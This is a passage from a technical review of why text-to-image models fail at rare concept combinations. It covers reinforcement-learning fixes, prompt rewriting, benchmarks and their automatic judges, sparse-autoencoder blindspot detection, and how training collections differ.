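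On this account, unlocking requires training on many prompts that fail for the same reason, with a few successes among them. Spatial relations made up 41 percent of the prompts sampled for training. By contrast, the model drew "a purple bear" as a toy, which the judge classed as a teddy bear and rejected every time. That failure comes from how the model interprets one phrase, so training on other prompts doesn't help. A score of zero can also be the judge's mistake.

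The explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't measure whether different prompts push the weights in the same direction. They studied only one base model and one method, and they used the same judge to supply the rewards and score the results. Spatial relations had both the largest share of the training prompts and the most room to improve, so the results don't show how much each mattered.

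To test how far the new skill extends, Zhang and Liu trained the same base model themselves, using only spatial relations and 60 of the 80 kinds of object in GenEval. The table shows percentages for prompts in which both objects were among the 60 and for prompts in which both were among the other 20. "Unsolved" prompts are those the original model had failed 32 times.

| Images generated in training | Practised objects, all prompts | Practised objects, unsolved prompts | New objects, all prompts | New objects, unsolved prompts |
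|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 17 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| 26,000 | 24 | 3 | 25 | 4 |
| 44,000 | 30 | 14 | 25 | 6 |
| 78,000 | 53 | 45 | 40 | 14 |
| 95,000 | 54 | 41 | 42 | 13 |

Early in training, both groups improved slightly, but the model still solved almost none of the previously unsolved prompts. It began to solve them later, mainly for objects it had practised placing, so it didn't learn "left of" as a rule that applies equally to everything. Having practised the exact prompt made no measurable difference. The model made almost no further progress over the last 17,000 images, but this was a single training run, and a longer or different one might have closed the gap.

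If the same holds for roles, rewarding a model for drawing animals in various jobs might eventually lead it to draw a hacker cat, and sooner if cats and hackers both appeared in the training prompts. Nobody has tested this, and fitting a hacker's posture to a cat's body is much harder than moving a cup to the left of an umbrella.

The gains came with a loss of variety. Zhang and Liu measured how much eight images of the same prompt differed, and the average difference fell from 0.36 to 0.24. The largest drop, from 0.39 to 0.22, was for spatial relations, where the trained model tended to repeat one layout. Some loss is unavoidable, because wrong images vary in ways that correct ones can't. But a version trained without the penalty for drifting lost even more variety, giving every image the same pale background. It also drew the purple bear as an animal, so the penalty had preserved the old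 reading of the phrase as well as some of the variety.

Flow-GRPO adds no training images, so its success with the eleven hardest prompts shows that even 128 failures don't necessarily mean the original training images were inadequate. The model lacked feedback on which of its own layouts matched the prompt.

### Describing the picture instead of naming it

Users who can't retrain an image model can have a language model rewrite their prompt. "Hacker cat" might become "a tabby cat in a black hoodie sits upright at a desk, its front paws on a keyboard and green code on the screen", which describes visible things instead of naming a role. In *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an open image generator, stronger language models generally wrote better prompts, and different image models needed different rewriters.

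Rewriting may still not be enough if the image model keeps falling back on a common picture. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Rare-to-Frequent*, present a method, R2F, that also changes what the model receives while it is drawing. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the prompt into its objects and looks for rare combinations, such as "furry frog".
2. It keeps the attribute and replaces the object with one that suits it better, which gives "furry dog".
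3. It rates from 1 to 5 how much fine detail the attribute needs.
4. The image model alternates between the two prompts in the early denoising steps and then continues with the original alone. With 50 steps, the alternation lasts for about 5 steps at the lowest rating and 40 at the highest.

For a hacker cat, the language model might pair "a hooded cat at a keyboard" with "a hooded man at a keyboard". The early steps, which largely determine the layout, would produce an upright figure with its arms stretched towards the keys. Only the cat prompt would apply in the later steps, ideally turning the figure into a cat.

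To explain why this can work, Park, Kim and colleagues use a simplified model in which an image has just two coordinates, one for the attribute and one for the animal. For "furry dog", the image model knows both. For "furry frog", it knows the animal but is very unsure about the fur. Combining the two scores (the directions in which each prompt pushes the image) gives

α · *s*(*x* | furry frog) + (1 − α) · *s*(*x* | furry dog)

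with α between 0 and 1. The dog prompt makes the fur more certain but also pulls the animal towards a dog. If the model is unsure enough about the fur, some value of α gives a better result than the frog prompt alone.

The proof assumes that the attribute is the same on both animals. That is plausible for fur but not for hacking. A man's hands on a keyboard are a poor guide to how a cat's paws would look there, so the method might produce a cat with human arms.

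The researchers tested R2F on 320 prompts with rare combinations. The table shows how GPT-4o scored Stable Diffusion 3, out of 100, on five kinds of single-object prompt. "Paraphrase" means GPT-4o first reworded the prompt to make it easier to draw.

| Kind of prompt | Original prompt | Paraphrase | R2F | R2F and paraphrase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Property | 49.4 | 64.4 | 89.4 | 83.1 |
| Shape | 76.3 | 65.6 | 79.4 | 73.1 |
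| Texture | 53.1 | 55.6 | 81.9 | 82.0 |
| Action | 71.9 | 85.6 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Complex | 65.0 | 65.6 | 72.5 | 74.0 |

R2F helped most with properties, such as a hairy frog, and with textures. For actions, such as a yawning crab, simply rewording the prompt worked better. A hacker cat is closer to an action than to a texture, so a good description would probably account for most of the improvement. Each score covers only 40 prompts, though, and GPT-4o both wrote the substitutions and graded the images. Human graders also scored R2F's images higher than those from the original prompts, but by a smaller margin than GPT-4o did (86.3 against 66.9 for properties).

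In another experiment, Stable Diffusion 3 got worse at drawing flower-patterned animals as the animals became rarer in LAION-400M. The results were much better when the first few steps used the prompt "flower-patterned bear", which the model easily draws as a stuffed toy. The model could evidently put the pattern on rare animals but needed an easier prompt at the start.

*ADAPT* (2026) argues that switching back and forth between the two prompts gives the model imprecise guidance, and blends them steadily instead. Before blending, it removes the part of the rare prompt's vector that points in the same direction as the common prompt's, which leaves only what is special about the rare one. Park, Kim and colleagues had found that simpler kinds of blending did worse than switching, so the blending method seems to matter.

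### Does this fill the gap or avoid it?

Prompt rewriting and R2F work around the gap in the training data. The language model connects the word "hacker" with a hood, a keyboard and code, a connection the image model could have learned from the missing captions. The bare phrase will keep failing, because the training collection still has no hacker cats and the image model hasn't changed.

*Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* criticises R2F for depending on a language model's knowledge and neglecting the image model's own potential. Its method tries to cancel the image model's bias towards familiar combinations, much as other methods steer away from mode collisions. The criticism matters more to someone studying what the image model has learned than to someone who only wants the picture.

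Rewriting the prompt as a longer description is a useful test as well as a remedy. If the long description yields a good picture, the problem is the original phrase, and recaptioning existing images might be enough to fix it. If the description also fails, as it did for the running sunflower, the model may lack pictures of the parts interacting. Failure is weaker evidence than success, because R2F, another seed or further training might still produce the picture.

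Rewriting prompts also reduces the variety of images users get. "Hacker cat" could mean a cat in a T-shirt at a kitchen table or one soldering a circuit board, but a rewriter that always adds a hood and green code rules these out. The pictures would match the prompt more often but look more alike, as happened with Flow-GRPO.

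## How blindspots are found and counted

To test whether a model can draw a hacker cat, researchers can generate a hundred images and count the correct ones. Finding failures that nobody suspects is harder. Researchers either write prompts in advance and check the images against them, or compare a large set of generated images with real ones and look for differences. A list of prompts can include a hooded cat at a keyboard even if no photograph of one exists, but it covers only what a person or program put in it. Comparing images can reveal failures that nobody would have listed, but only for things that appear in the real images.

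### Adding concepts one at a time

ConceptMix, a 2024 test by Wu and colleagues, builds each prompt by randomly picking an object and adding *k* more concepts from eight categories: objects, colours, numbers, shapes, sizes, textures, styles and spatial relations. With *k* = 3, it might start with a cat and add a laptop, the colour blue and the relation "behind". It then assigns the colour to one of the objects at random. GPT-4o decides which object is behind the other, writes a sentence such as "A blue cat sits behind a laptop", and rejects impossible prompts, such as one for a triangular person, though it accepts a horse with a glass texture.

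To grade an image, GPT-4o writes a yes-or-no question for each concept and answers it from the picture. An image gets full marks only if all *k* + 1 answers are yes. Wu and colleagues gave eight models 300 prompts at each level from *k* = 1 to *k* = 7, and every model's score fell as *k* rose. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored close to zero at *k* = 3, and even DALL-E 3, the best of the eight, did poorly at *k* = 5. The 96 concepts allow about 145 billion combinations, so a model can't do well just by having seen the prompts.

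A model can handle some concepts much better than others in the same category. Playground v2.5, for example, drew red and green objects more reliably than brown and black ones, and did better with "right" than with "left".

Wu and colleagues left actions out of ConceptMix because most objects can't dance or cut anything. Its prompts can therefore combine a cat and a laptop in many ways, but they never describe a cat hacking. They also left out concepts that are hard for models to generate even alone, such as the number six.

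### Twenty-seven kinds of failure

Random prompts measure how much difficulty a model can handle, but they don't target the failures users complain about. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) started from those complaints and sorted them into 27 kinds of failure. It used 25 to 30 handwritten prompts for each kind, and people judged the images from five open models. Each prompt tests only one kind of failure, so a model that draws six stones in the wrong shape isn't marked wrong on counting. The table gives the percentage of correct images for three of the models in 2025.

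| Kind of prompt | FLUX-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | SDXL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Colour binding | 93 | 97 | 40 |
| Human action | 72 | 69 | 45 |
| Spatial relation | 50 | 23 | 10 |
| Negation | 25 | 46 | 46 |
| Surreal scene | 28 | 44 | 12 |
| Opposite of a normal relation | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Counting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 27 kinds | 51 | 40 | 21 |

The row for opposite relations is the closest to the horse riding an astronaut, and its 7 percent is two images out of 30. The zeros for counting partly reflect how demanding the prompts are. One asks for exactly two red apples and three yellow bananas on a plate. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium also scored zero on these prompts, but Zhang and Liu found it was right 55 percent of the time on a simpler counting test. Scores from tests like the one in the table can be used to rank kinds of failure within the test, but they are weak evidence of how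 often ordinary prompts fail.

### How automatic judges err

People can judge a few thousand images, but most tests need a model as the judge. In ConceptMix, GPT-4o's answers matched the human graders' majority answer 91 percent of the time on objects, 83 percent on numbers and 73 percent on spatial relations. The human graders agreed with each other 85 percent of the time, so some of GPT-4o's disagreement with them probably comes from questions without a clear answer.

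When an image has to pass every question, a judge's small errors add up. If the judge answers each question correctly 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a perfect image with eight concepts would get full marks only 43 percent of the time. People make the opposite mistake with long prompts and score images too high. At *k* = 7, they gave much higher scores than GPT-4o, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overlooked details.

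A model acting as a judge also tends to agree with whatever it has just read. Hayes and colleagues found that a model was more likely to confirm that an image was right if they showed it the original prompt. They therefore asked it an open question, such as how many dogs there are, and had a language model compare the answer with the prompt. The verdicts matched human ones 67 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for VQAScore, a common measure based on the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows the prompt. But on surreal scenes, which would include a hacker cat, the new method agreed with people less than half the time.

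Automatic judges are less reliable on images from better generators. *LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) measured how often a judge scores a correct image higher than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Two judges that rely on GPT-4o scored 0.80 to 0.92 on images from two open models but only 0.54 to 0.68 on images from two leading commercial systems. The open models made blatant errors, such as missing or deformed objects, while the commercial systems made subtle ones, such as a reversed relation. The high scores that Lei and colleagues report for rare pairs also came from an automatic judge, so they warrant caution.

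Models check pictures better when the task is broken into smaller steps. In *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), a model draws a box around each die in a picture, checks every box and tries again if one is wrong. An ordinary program then counts the boxes, instead of the model being asked whether there are 23 dice. On 117 difficult questions, this raised agreement with people from 68 to 92 percent.

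Hu and colleagues drop a prompt from a model's score if the boxes are never correct, which happened more often with weaker models. Some images too muddled to mark may therefore have been excluded when they should have counted as failures, which would make the weaker models look better than they are.

### What the newest systems still miss

*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) notes that *FineGRAIN* covers open research models, not the commercial systems most people use. The best recent evidence on commercial systems comes from two tests published in October 2026.

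Hu and colleagues collected 801 prompts that they expected even the strongest systems to get wrong. In one, a compass needle on a boat has to point toward the setting sun. In another, a football team celebrates because it got the lowest score. The table gives the percentage of scored prompts whose image met every hard requirement, as of October 2026.

| System | All prompts | Counterfactual scenes | Exact quantities | Physical consistency | Space and perspective |
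|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 23.9 | 27.8 | 17.1 | 13.1 | 11.2 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro (ByteDance) | 15.1 | 24.1 | 10.4 | 13.8 | 9.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 (OpenAI) | 14.9 | 23.0 | 13.2 | 8.1 | 18.4 |
| FLUX.2 dev (open) | 3.5 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 5.6 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 with rewritten prompts | 33.0 | 33.0 | 24.3 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code | 40.5 | 38.4 | 40.8 | 25.6 | 26.7 |

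These systems do far better on prompts not selected for difficulty. GPT-Image-2 scored 10.2 percent on Hu and colleagues' prompts, but they mention that it reached 74.6 percent on another recent test, which asks for pictures for subjects such as music and biology. Recent models score about 90 percent on the much simpler GenEval. OpenAI's systems have also improved on Hu and colleagues' prompts with each release, from 5.2 percent for GPT-Image-1 to 14.9 percent for GPT-Image-2.5.

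The last two rows of the table help explain the failures. GPT-Image-2.5's score more than doubled when a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote its prompts. The gain was largest, from 6.5 to 55.8 percent, on prompts that leave something to work out, such as 23 dice that add up to 131. The image model could often draw the answer once the language model had worked it out. Rewriting lowered the score on prompts about space and perspective. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by writing a program that draws the picture, though its pictures were less attractive.

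Abraham and colleagues used simple scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders. Each prompt stated the number of objects and added one, three or six constraints, such as "every cube has a sphere behind it". Two of the researchers labelled the objects in each image by hand, and a logic program checked the labels against the constraints.

| Constraints | Gemini 3 Pro Image | Expected if independent | GPT-Image-2 | Expected if independent |
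|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 85% | – | 58% | – |
| 3 | 48% | 67% | 20% | 40% |
| 6 | 20% | 47% | 0% | 23% |

The expected figures are a rough calculation from the single-constraint results, in which the number of objects has to be right only once. Both systems scored well below them, which supports the argument by Vatsa, Bharati and Singh that requirements interfere with each other. The evidence is limited because each of the lower rows has only 25 prompts, and those prompts may contain more of the difficult constraints. GPT-Image-2 also ran at a low-quality setting.

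On prompts with one constraint, the systems did worst when a relation had to hold for every object of some kind. GPT-Image-2 succeeded on 20 percent of prompts like the one about cubes and spheres, and Gemini on 67 percent. Wrong object counts were a large part of the problem for GPT-Image-2, whose success rate on single-constraint prompts rises from 58 to 83 percent if the total is ignored.

The best systems of late 2026 still often get exact quantities, physical consequences and scene-wide rules wrong. Combining a single unusual pair of concepts is easier, and they can probably draw a hacker cat. Neither test shows how many of these failures come from missing training data, because nobody outside the companies can search that data. Coloured blocks are common, though, so a shortage of pictures of the blocks themselves probably doesn't explain the second set of results. Neither test includes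 OpenAI's newer Images 2.6.

### Looking for differences nobody listed

Bohacek and colleagues worked without any list of failures. Their method compares real and generated images in five steps.

1. They took 10,000 captioned images at random from LAION-5B, the collection that the four models they studied had learned from.
2. Each model generated a new image from each caption, which gave pairs of a real and a generated image with the same description.
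3. DINOv2, a vision network that learned from images without captions, turned every image into 261 vectors.
4. A sparse autoencoder rewrote each vector as a mixture of a few patterns out of 32,000. Each pattern stands for a concept, and its weight in the mixture is the concept's activation.
5. For every concept, they compared the average activation in the generated images with the average in the real ones.

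The fourth step replaces a list of concepts written by people. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild its input from a small number of parts. If **a** is a vector from DINOv2, the autoencoder looks for weights *z* and patterns **d** such that

**a** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*₃₂₀₀₀**d**₃₂₀₀₀

where at most five of the weights differ from zero. With so few parts available, it pays to learn patterns that recur in many pictures, such as a wing or a wooden surface. The researchers trained it on 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet. They also required each pattern to be a weighted average of real image vectors, because ordinary sparse autoencoders can learn quite different patterns each time someone trains them.

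The score for concept *k* is

δ(*k*) = σ(mean activation in generated images − mean activation in real images)

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal averages give 0.5. The limits for a blindspot, 0.1 and 0.9, correspond to differences of about −2.2 and +2.2. If a concept's average activation is 3.0 in the real images and 0.5 in the generated ones, the difference is −2.5 and δ is 0.08, so the model suppresses the concept. The researchers rescaled the differences for their plots, which shifts the limits somewhat.

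All four models had more strongly suppressed concepts than strongly exaggerated ones. Kandinsky suppressed bird feeders, Stable Diffusion 1.5 suppressed DVD discs, and all four left out the plain white areas of documents, which few people would have thought to test for. The exaggerated concepts included wooden background textures, palm trees and dark shadows under animals.

A low δ shows that a model seldom draws something, but the model may still be able to. To test this, Bohacek and colleagues had ChatGPT write 50 prompts about bird feeders and 50 about DVD discs, and generated five images for each prompt. Kandinsky sometimes drew a string or a holder but generally not a whole feeder, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 could draw one. Kandinsky could draw DVD discs, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 generally couldn't. Different wording and new seeds didn't fix these failures, which makes it more likely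 that each model is unable to draw the concept it missed.

The researchers also looked at preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of images to favour the one people liked better. They compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version tuned by direct preference optimization. For each caption, they measured the distance between the concept activations of the real image and the generated one. The tuned version had a lower median distance and a narrower spread, so its images were closer in content to the real ones. This need not conflict with the loss of variety that Zhang and Liu observed after reinforcement learning, because a model can stay close to each caption's real image and still produce eight similar images for one prompt. The result doesn't show whether tuning brought back any particular suppressed concept.

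### What the comparison misses

The autoencoder finds patterns but doesn't label them, so people have to look at the images that activate a pattern most and decide what they have in common. Bohacek and colleagues tried using GPT-4o for this. They gave it a picture of a ring on a wooden surface and a heatmap that marked the wood. GPT-4o described the ring, even after they had explained the heatmap in detail. It identified the wood only when they masked the rest of the picture.

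Captions are another source of error. If a real photograph shows a bird feeder but its caption mentions only the bird, a model given that caption isn't asked to draw the feeder, but leaving it out still counts as a failure. Some of the largest differences between real and generated images came from such vague captions. Very small differences can also be misleading, because some came from models copying pictures they had memorised.

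The method also can't find concepts that DINOv2 or the autoencoder represents poorly. A sample of 10,000 images will contain few or no examples of the rarest concepts. If one image in 100,000 shows an ocarina, the sample will probably contain no ocarinas.

The method is even worse at detecting missing combinations of concepts. If LAION-5B has no picture of a hacker cat, the sample has none either, no caption describes one, and the models don't draw one. A pattern that responded only to hacker cats would then have an average activation of zero in both sets of images. Its δ would be 0.5, the same score as a concept that a model draws as often as it should.

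Bohacek and colleagues examined pairs of concepts by recording which patterns were active together. The generated images had about as many active pairs as the real ones, but a substantial share of the pairs were different. This comparison can reveal a pair that appears in the real images but not in the generated ones, though not a pair that is missing from both. It also wouldn't distinguish a cat that is hacking from a cat on a hacker's lap.

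### What a model draws by default and when asked

*DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) separately measures what a model draws by default and what it can draw when asked. For example, a model that always draws a wooden table when the prompt is "a table" may still be able to draw a glass one. The researchers took 30 everyday objects from the COCO photographs and had a language model list their possible attributes, 494 in all. The language model then wrote plain prompts, such as "a table in a living room", and detailed ones, such as "a metal table in a living room".

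For each image, a vision model estimates the probability that the picture shows a wooden table, a metal table, a glass table and so on. The score of an attribute *a* is

*S*(*a*) = mean probability of *a* − mean probability of the other attributes of the same type

Suppose the images for the plain prompt average 0.9 for wood and 0.1 each for metal and glass. The score *S* for wood is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and for metal it is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. The Does-It score is 1 minus the average absolute value of *S* over all the plain prompts, so a model that draws every material equally often gets 1. The Can-It score is the average *S* for the attribute specified in each detailed prompt.

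| Model (2025) | Does-It | Can-It |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int (Meta, unreleased) | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.785 | 0.326 |

Teotia and colleagues see a trade-off in which larger models follow detailed prompts better but produce less varied images by default. Four models with different designs and training data are weak evidence for that, and the largest, FLUX.1-dev, doesn't have the highest Can-It score. In a more convincing test on a single model, raising Flow-Int's guidance strength from 2 to 7.5 increased its Can-It score from 0.261 to 0.315 and reduced its Does-It score from 0.839 to 0.802.

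By default, all the models generated mostly passenger planes, wooden tables and perched birds, though some could generate military planes, glass tables and flying birds when prompted to.

Conversely, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large often drew birds with closed wings when the prompt didn't mention wings, but struggled when the prompt specified them. Flow-Int showed the same pattern with full refrigerators. Both models had clearly learned what these things look like. Reporting bias is a plausible explanation, since people rarely write that a bird's wings are closed.

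Teotia and colleagues also compared generated images directly with training data, which few studies have done. They used a version of Flow-Int trained only on the CC-12M collection and scored each object's attributes in the training images the same way as in the generated ones. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85. For example, ceramic bowls were common in both sets of images, and wooden bowls were rare in both. Flying birds were an exception. They were fairly common in the training images but rare in the output, so adding more pictures of them might not change how the model shows birds by default.

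The correlation is strong evidence that a model's defaults reflect its training images, but it may be somewhat inflated. The same vision model scored both sets, so any tendency to mislabel objects as ceramic would have raised both scores. The correlation also covers only attributes that the prompt leaves unspecified. It doesn't show that a model fails to draw a rare attribute on request, which is the relevant failure for a prompt like "hacker cat".

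Teotia and colleagues also used only plausible attributes and had the language model skip unnatural prompts. Their test can show that a model nearly always draws birds perching, but it leaves out most of the odd combinations that would be missing from a web collection.

### Rare features inside the model

In *RAIGen*, Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for rare attributes without listing any in advance. They generate many images from one prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor", and record the denoising network's internal values at the last step. A sparse autoencoder splits these values into features, much as in the study by Bohacek and colleagues, except that here the input comes from inside the generator. This autoencoder learns broad and detailed features together, but the researchers use only the broad ones because the detailed ones tend to break a concept into fragments.

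Each feature then gets a minority score,

*s* = *d* · (1 − *ν*)

where *ν* is the share of images in which the feature is active. The other factor, *d*, measures how far the images that activate the feature differ from the average image, according to CLIP. Both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Rarity alone isn't enough, since a feature that seldom activates may be noise. With *d* = 0.8, a feature has a score of 0.76 if *ν* is 0.05 and 0.08 if *ν* is 0.9.

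For doctors, the search found women, framed portraits and medical charts in the background. For a speeding train, it found large plumes of smoke. Two vision models detected attributes found this way in about 20 percent of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL. In a study, 25 people each counted the attributes in ten images per profession. The average attribute appeared in 0.7 of ten images of chief executives and 2.6 of ten images of sheriffs.

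These attributes are uncommon, but a user who generated a few dozen images would see most of them. Adding them to the prompt made the output much more even and only slightly reduced how well the images fitted the original prompt. On FLUX.1-schnell, a newer kind of network, more of the search's top-ranked features had no clear meaning.

Sreelatha and colleagues define a minority attribute as one that the model draws with a probability above zero, and they acknowledge that their method can't find anything the model hasn't learned. For the prompt "a photo of a hacker", the method might find the occasional hacker in daylight or without a hood, but it would find a cat only if the model sometimes drew one from that prompt.

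A search for missing combinations has to begin with prompts, because a prompt can describe something that doesn't appear in the reference images or the model's usual output. ConceptMix shows how a program can produce such prompts in bulk. The same approach could cover roles by pairing each animal on a list with each occupation on another. People would have to judge at least a sample of the images, because automatic judges can be unreliable on surreal scenes. Someone would also have to search the training images for each failed pair, which is possible only if the developer has released them.

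## How the gaps differ between training collections

Two image generators may both fail to draw a hacker cat because both learned from pictures on the web, where hacker cats are rare. A model trained on museum collections or licensed photographs learned from a different selection, so it may be unable to draw things that a web-trained model draws easily. Web collections largely share the same common individual concepts, but they can lack different combinations of concepts, so models trained on similar pictures can still have quite different blindspots.

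### Which concepts are common

Udandarao and colleagues compared how often their 4,029 concepts occur in four collections by correlating the counts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the counts rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

| | CC-12M | YFCC-15M | LAION-400M |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CC-3M | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| CC-12M | – | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| YFCC-15M | – | – | 0.76 |

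Even the lowest figure is fairly high, given that LAION-400M is more than a hundred times the size of CC-3M and was filtered differently. Udandarao and colleagues attribute the agreement to the collections' common source. Many concepts are rare on the web, so they are also rare in every collection taken from it. A developer who adds a second web collection to the first will therefore mostly get more examples of concepts that were already common.

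The exact figures are uncertain, because three of the correlations can't all be correct for the same set of concepts. If CC-3M and CC-12M correlate with YFCC-15M at 0.96 and 0.97, they must correlate with each other at about 0.86 or more, but the table lists 0.79. The researchers may have left out different concepts for different pairs of collections, or one figure may be a misprint.

A high correlation can also come mainly from a few very common concepts, such as "man" and "tree", and hide large differences among rare ones. The concepts came from existing tests, so the comparison leaves out anything that no test covered. The makers of CC-3M also deliberately kept proper nouns out of its captions, so a generator trained on it would get actors' faces without their names. This gap hardly affects the counts of ordinary nouns.

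Some models share gaps because they were trained on the same data. Zeng and colleagues observe that developers who publish their training data often use the same few sources, such as CC-12M, JourneyDB and SA-1B.

### The same counts with different pairs

Suppose two collections of a million images each contain the same number of cats and the same number of hackers.

| | Collection A | Collection B |
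|---|---:|---:|
| Cats | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hackers | 200 | 200 |
| Cats that are hackers | 0 | 40 |

The single counts match perfectly, but only collection A lacks the hacker cat. In general, if *n*ₐ of *N* images show one concept and *n*ᵦ show another, the number *k* that show both can be anything in the range

max(0, *n*ₐ + *n*ᵦ − *N*) ≤ *k* ≤ min(*n*ₐ, *n*ᵦ)

For the cats and hackers, *k* can be anywhere from 0 to 200, and chance would give 2. Counts of individual concepts therefore set an upper limit on how often a combination appears, but provide little other information about it.

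Udandarao and colleagues didn't count pairs, so their correlations don't show how much real collections differ in the pairs they lack. Some indirect evidence suggests that web collections lack many of the same pairs. Qu and Xie found that pair frequencies in LAION-400M also predicted the mistakes of a system built on OpenAI's own CLIP, whose training data is private. That makes sense if pairs are rare because people seldom photograph them. But the gaps also depend on a collection's purpose. For example, a stock-photo agency is more likely than a museum to have a staged picture of a cat in a hood at a keyboard.

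Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023) wanted the training pictures for their generator, PixArt-α, to show varied combinations of objects. *PIXART-α* explains that LAION is a poor source of these because it consists mostly of plain product previews from shopping sites. The team instead used SAM, a collection of photographs made for teaching programs to outline objects, and had the model LLaVA write the captions. The table shows their noun counts.

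| Images and captions | Distinct nouns used more than 10 times | Nouns per image |
|---|---:|---:|
| LAION, web captions | 210,000 | 6.4 |
| LAION, LLaVA captions | 85,000 | 20.9 |
| SAM, LLaVA captions | 23,000 | 29.3 |
| The developers' own images | 152,000 | 12.2 |

Judging by the total noun counts, each row covers about 11 million images, so size doesn't explain the differences. The second and third rows also use the same captioning model. SAM has 40 percent more nouns per image than LAION but only about a quarter as many distinct nouns.

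The number of nouns per image strongly affects how many combinations a collection covers. A caption with 29 different nouns contains about 400 pairs, while one with six contains 15. A model trained on SAM could therefore learn a lot about how familiar things appear together but have no examples of a rarer object such as an ocarina.

The first row probably exaggerates the vocabulary of the web captions, since many of their rare nouns are likely to be brand names, product codes or misspellings. One caption that Chen and colleagues reproduce is a dealer's description of a gold coin, including its grade. Recaptioning reduced the count from 210,000 nouns to 85,000, so it removed some real names along with the clutter.

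### Four models and their blindspots

Bohacek and colleagues offer the most detailed comparison of what different models get wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder to score how much each of four models suppresses or exaggerates 32,000 concepts, then correlated Stable Diffusion 1.5's scores with those of the other three. Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation in one model's scores that the other model's scores account for.

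| Model | Correlation with Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Share of variation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.82 | 67% |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 0.46 | 21% |
| PixArt-α | 0.41 | 17% |

The two versions of Stable Diffusion share most of their blindspots, as expected given their similar design and training. The other two models have many blindspots of their own.

Chen and colleagues, who developed PixArt-α, say they started from a network that had learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs, trained it on SAM, and finished with 10 million images of their own and JourneyDB, a collection of pictures generated with Midjourney. Bohacek and colleagues instead describe all four models as trained on LAION-5B, or on subsets or derivatives of it. This discrepancy makes the comparison weaker evidence that design matters more than data.

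PixArt-α learned mainly from different pictures than Stable Diffusion 1.5 did. If shared pictures were the main reason for shared blindspots, Kandinsky's blindspots should correlate with Stable Diffusion 1.5's much more strongly than PixArt-α's do, but the correlation is only slightly higher. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the training collection alone determines a model's blindspots, since Kandinsky's design also differs from Stable Diffusion's.

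The test setup probably raised the correlations in some ways and lowered them in others. All four models received the same 10,000 captions, so when a caption omitted something in the photograph, every model was likely to leave it out, which would look like a shared blindspot. But the models' settings differed, which could make them look less alike than their training made them. Kandinsky ran with 100 denoising steps and a guidance strength of 4, while the others ran with 50 steps and a strength of 7.5. The researchers also ran the 1,024-pixel version of PixArt-α at 512 pixels.

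Single examples are easier to interpret. All four models leave out the white areas of documents, but PixArt-α was trained on other images, so a shortage in LAION can't fully explain the omission. The captions or the way these models work seem more likely causes. Only Kandinsky missed the pan. PixArt-α's success isn't evidence about what LAION contains, but the two versions of Stable Diffusion did learn pans from it.

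Bohacek and colleagues also searched for concepts that only one model exaggerates and found no clear case. The models seem to exaggerate the same concepts, but some omissions are specific to one model. A user whose model omits a concept may therefore want to try another model before concluding that the web has too few examples of it.

### Models trained on openly licensed images

Copyright lawsuits have led several developers to avoid web collections and train only on pictures that are licensed for that use or out of copyright. The resulting models are useful for studying gaps because their developers can say where the pictures came from and sometimes what is missing.

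Mitsua Diffusion One was an early model of this kind. According to Willison in *mitsua-diffusion-one*, its training images seem to have come mainly from art galleries that release their collections freely, such as the Metropolitan Museum of Art.

In *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2024) downloaded Flickr photographs with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on certain conditions, and dropped those whose licence forbids adaptations. That left 67 million images, of which 26 million can also be used commercially. Fewer than a third of the images came with any text, often just a title or a web address, so they used the captioning model BLIP-2 to generate all the captions.

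They then trained models with the same design as Stable Diffusion 2 and asked people to choose between the new models' pictures and Stable Diffusion 2's. People preferred the new models' pictures 37 percent of the time when the models were trained on only the commercial images, and 38 percent when they were trained on the full set. With a larger network, the difference from Stable Diffusion 2 was no longer statistically significant. Leaving out the web collection therefore reduced general quality only slightly, at least for the fairly ordinary prompts in this test.

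The gap between Stable Diffusion 2 and the CommonCanvas model was larger for specific characters and people. Stable Diffusion 2 drew a recognisable Elsa from the film *Frozen*, but the CommonCanvas model didn't. The CommonCanvas model was also worse at celebrities, though it could draw some of them. Its Flickr training pictures are about a decade old, so anything that became common later will also be scarce in them.

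Some of these gaps are in the captions rather than the pictures. BLIP-2 captioned a picture of Snoopy as a black and white cartoon dog with black ears. A model trained on that pair can learn what Snoopy looks like but not his name. Gokaslan and colleagues call this process "telephoning", after the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it is passed on. Prompts that described a famous character without naming it, such as a teenage wizard with round glasses, could still produce a likeness, although it resembled the character less than Stable Diffusion 2's did.

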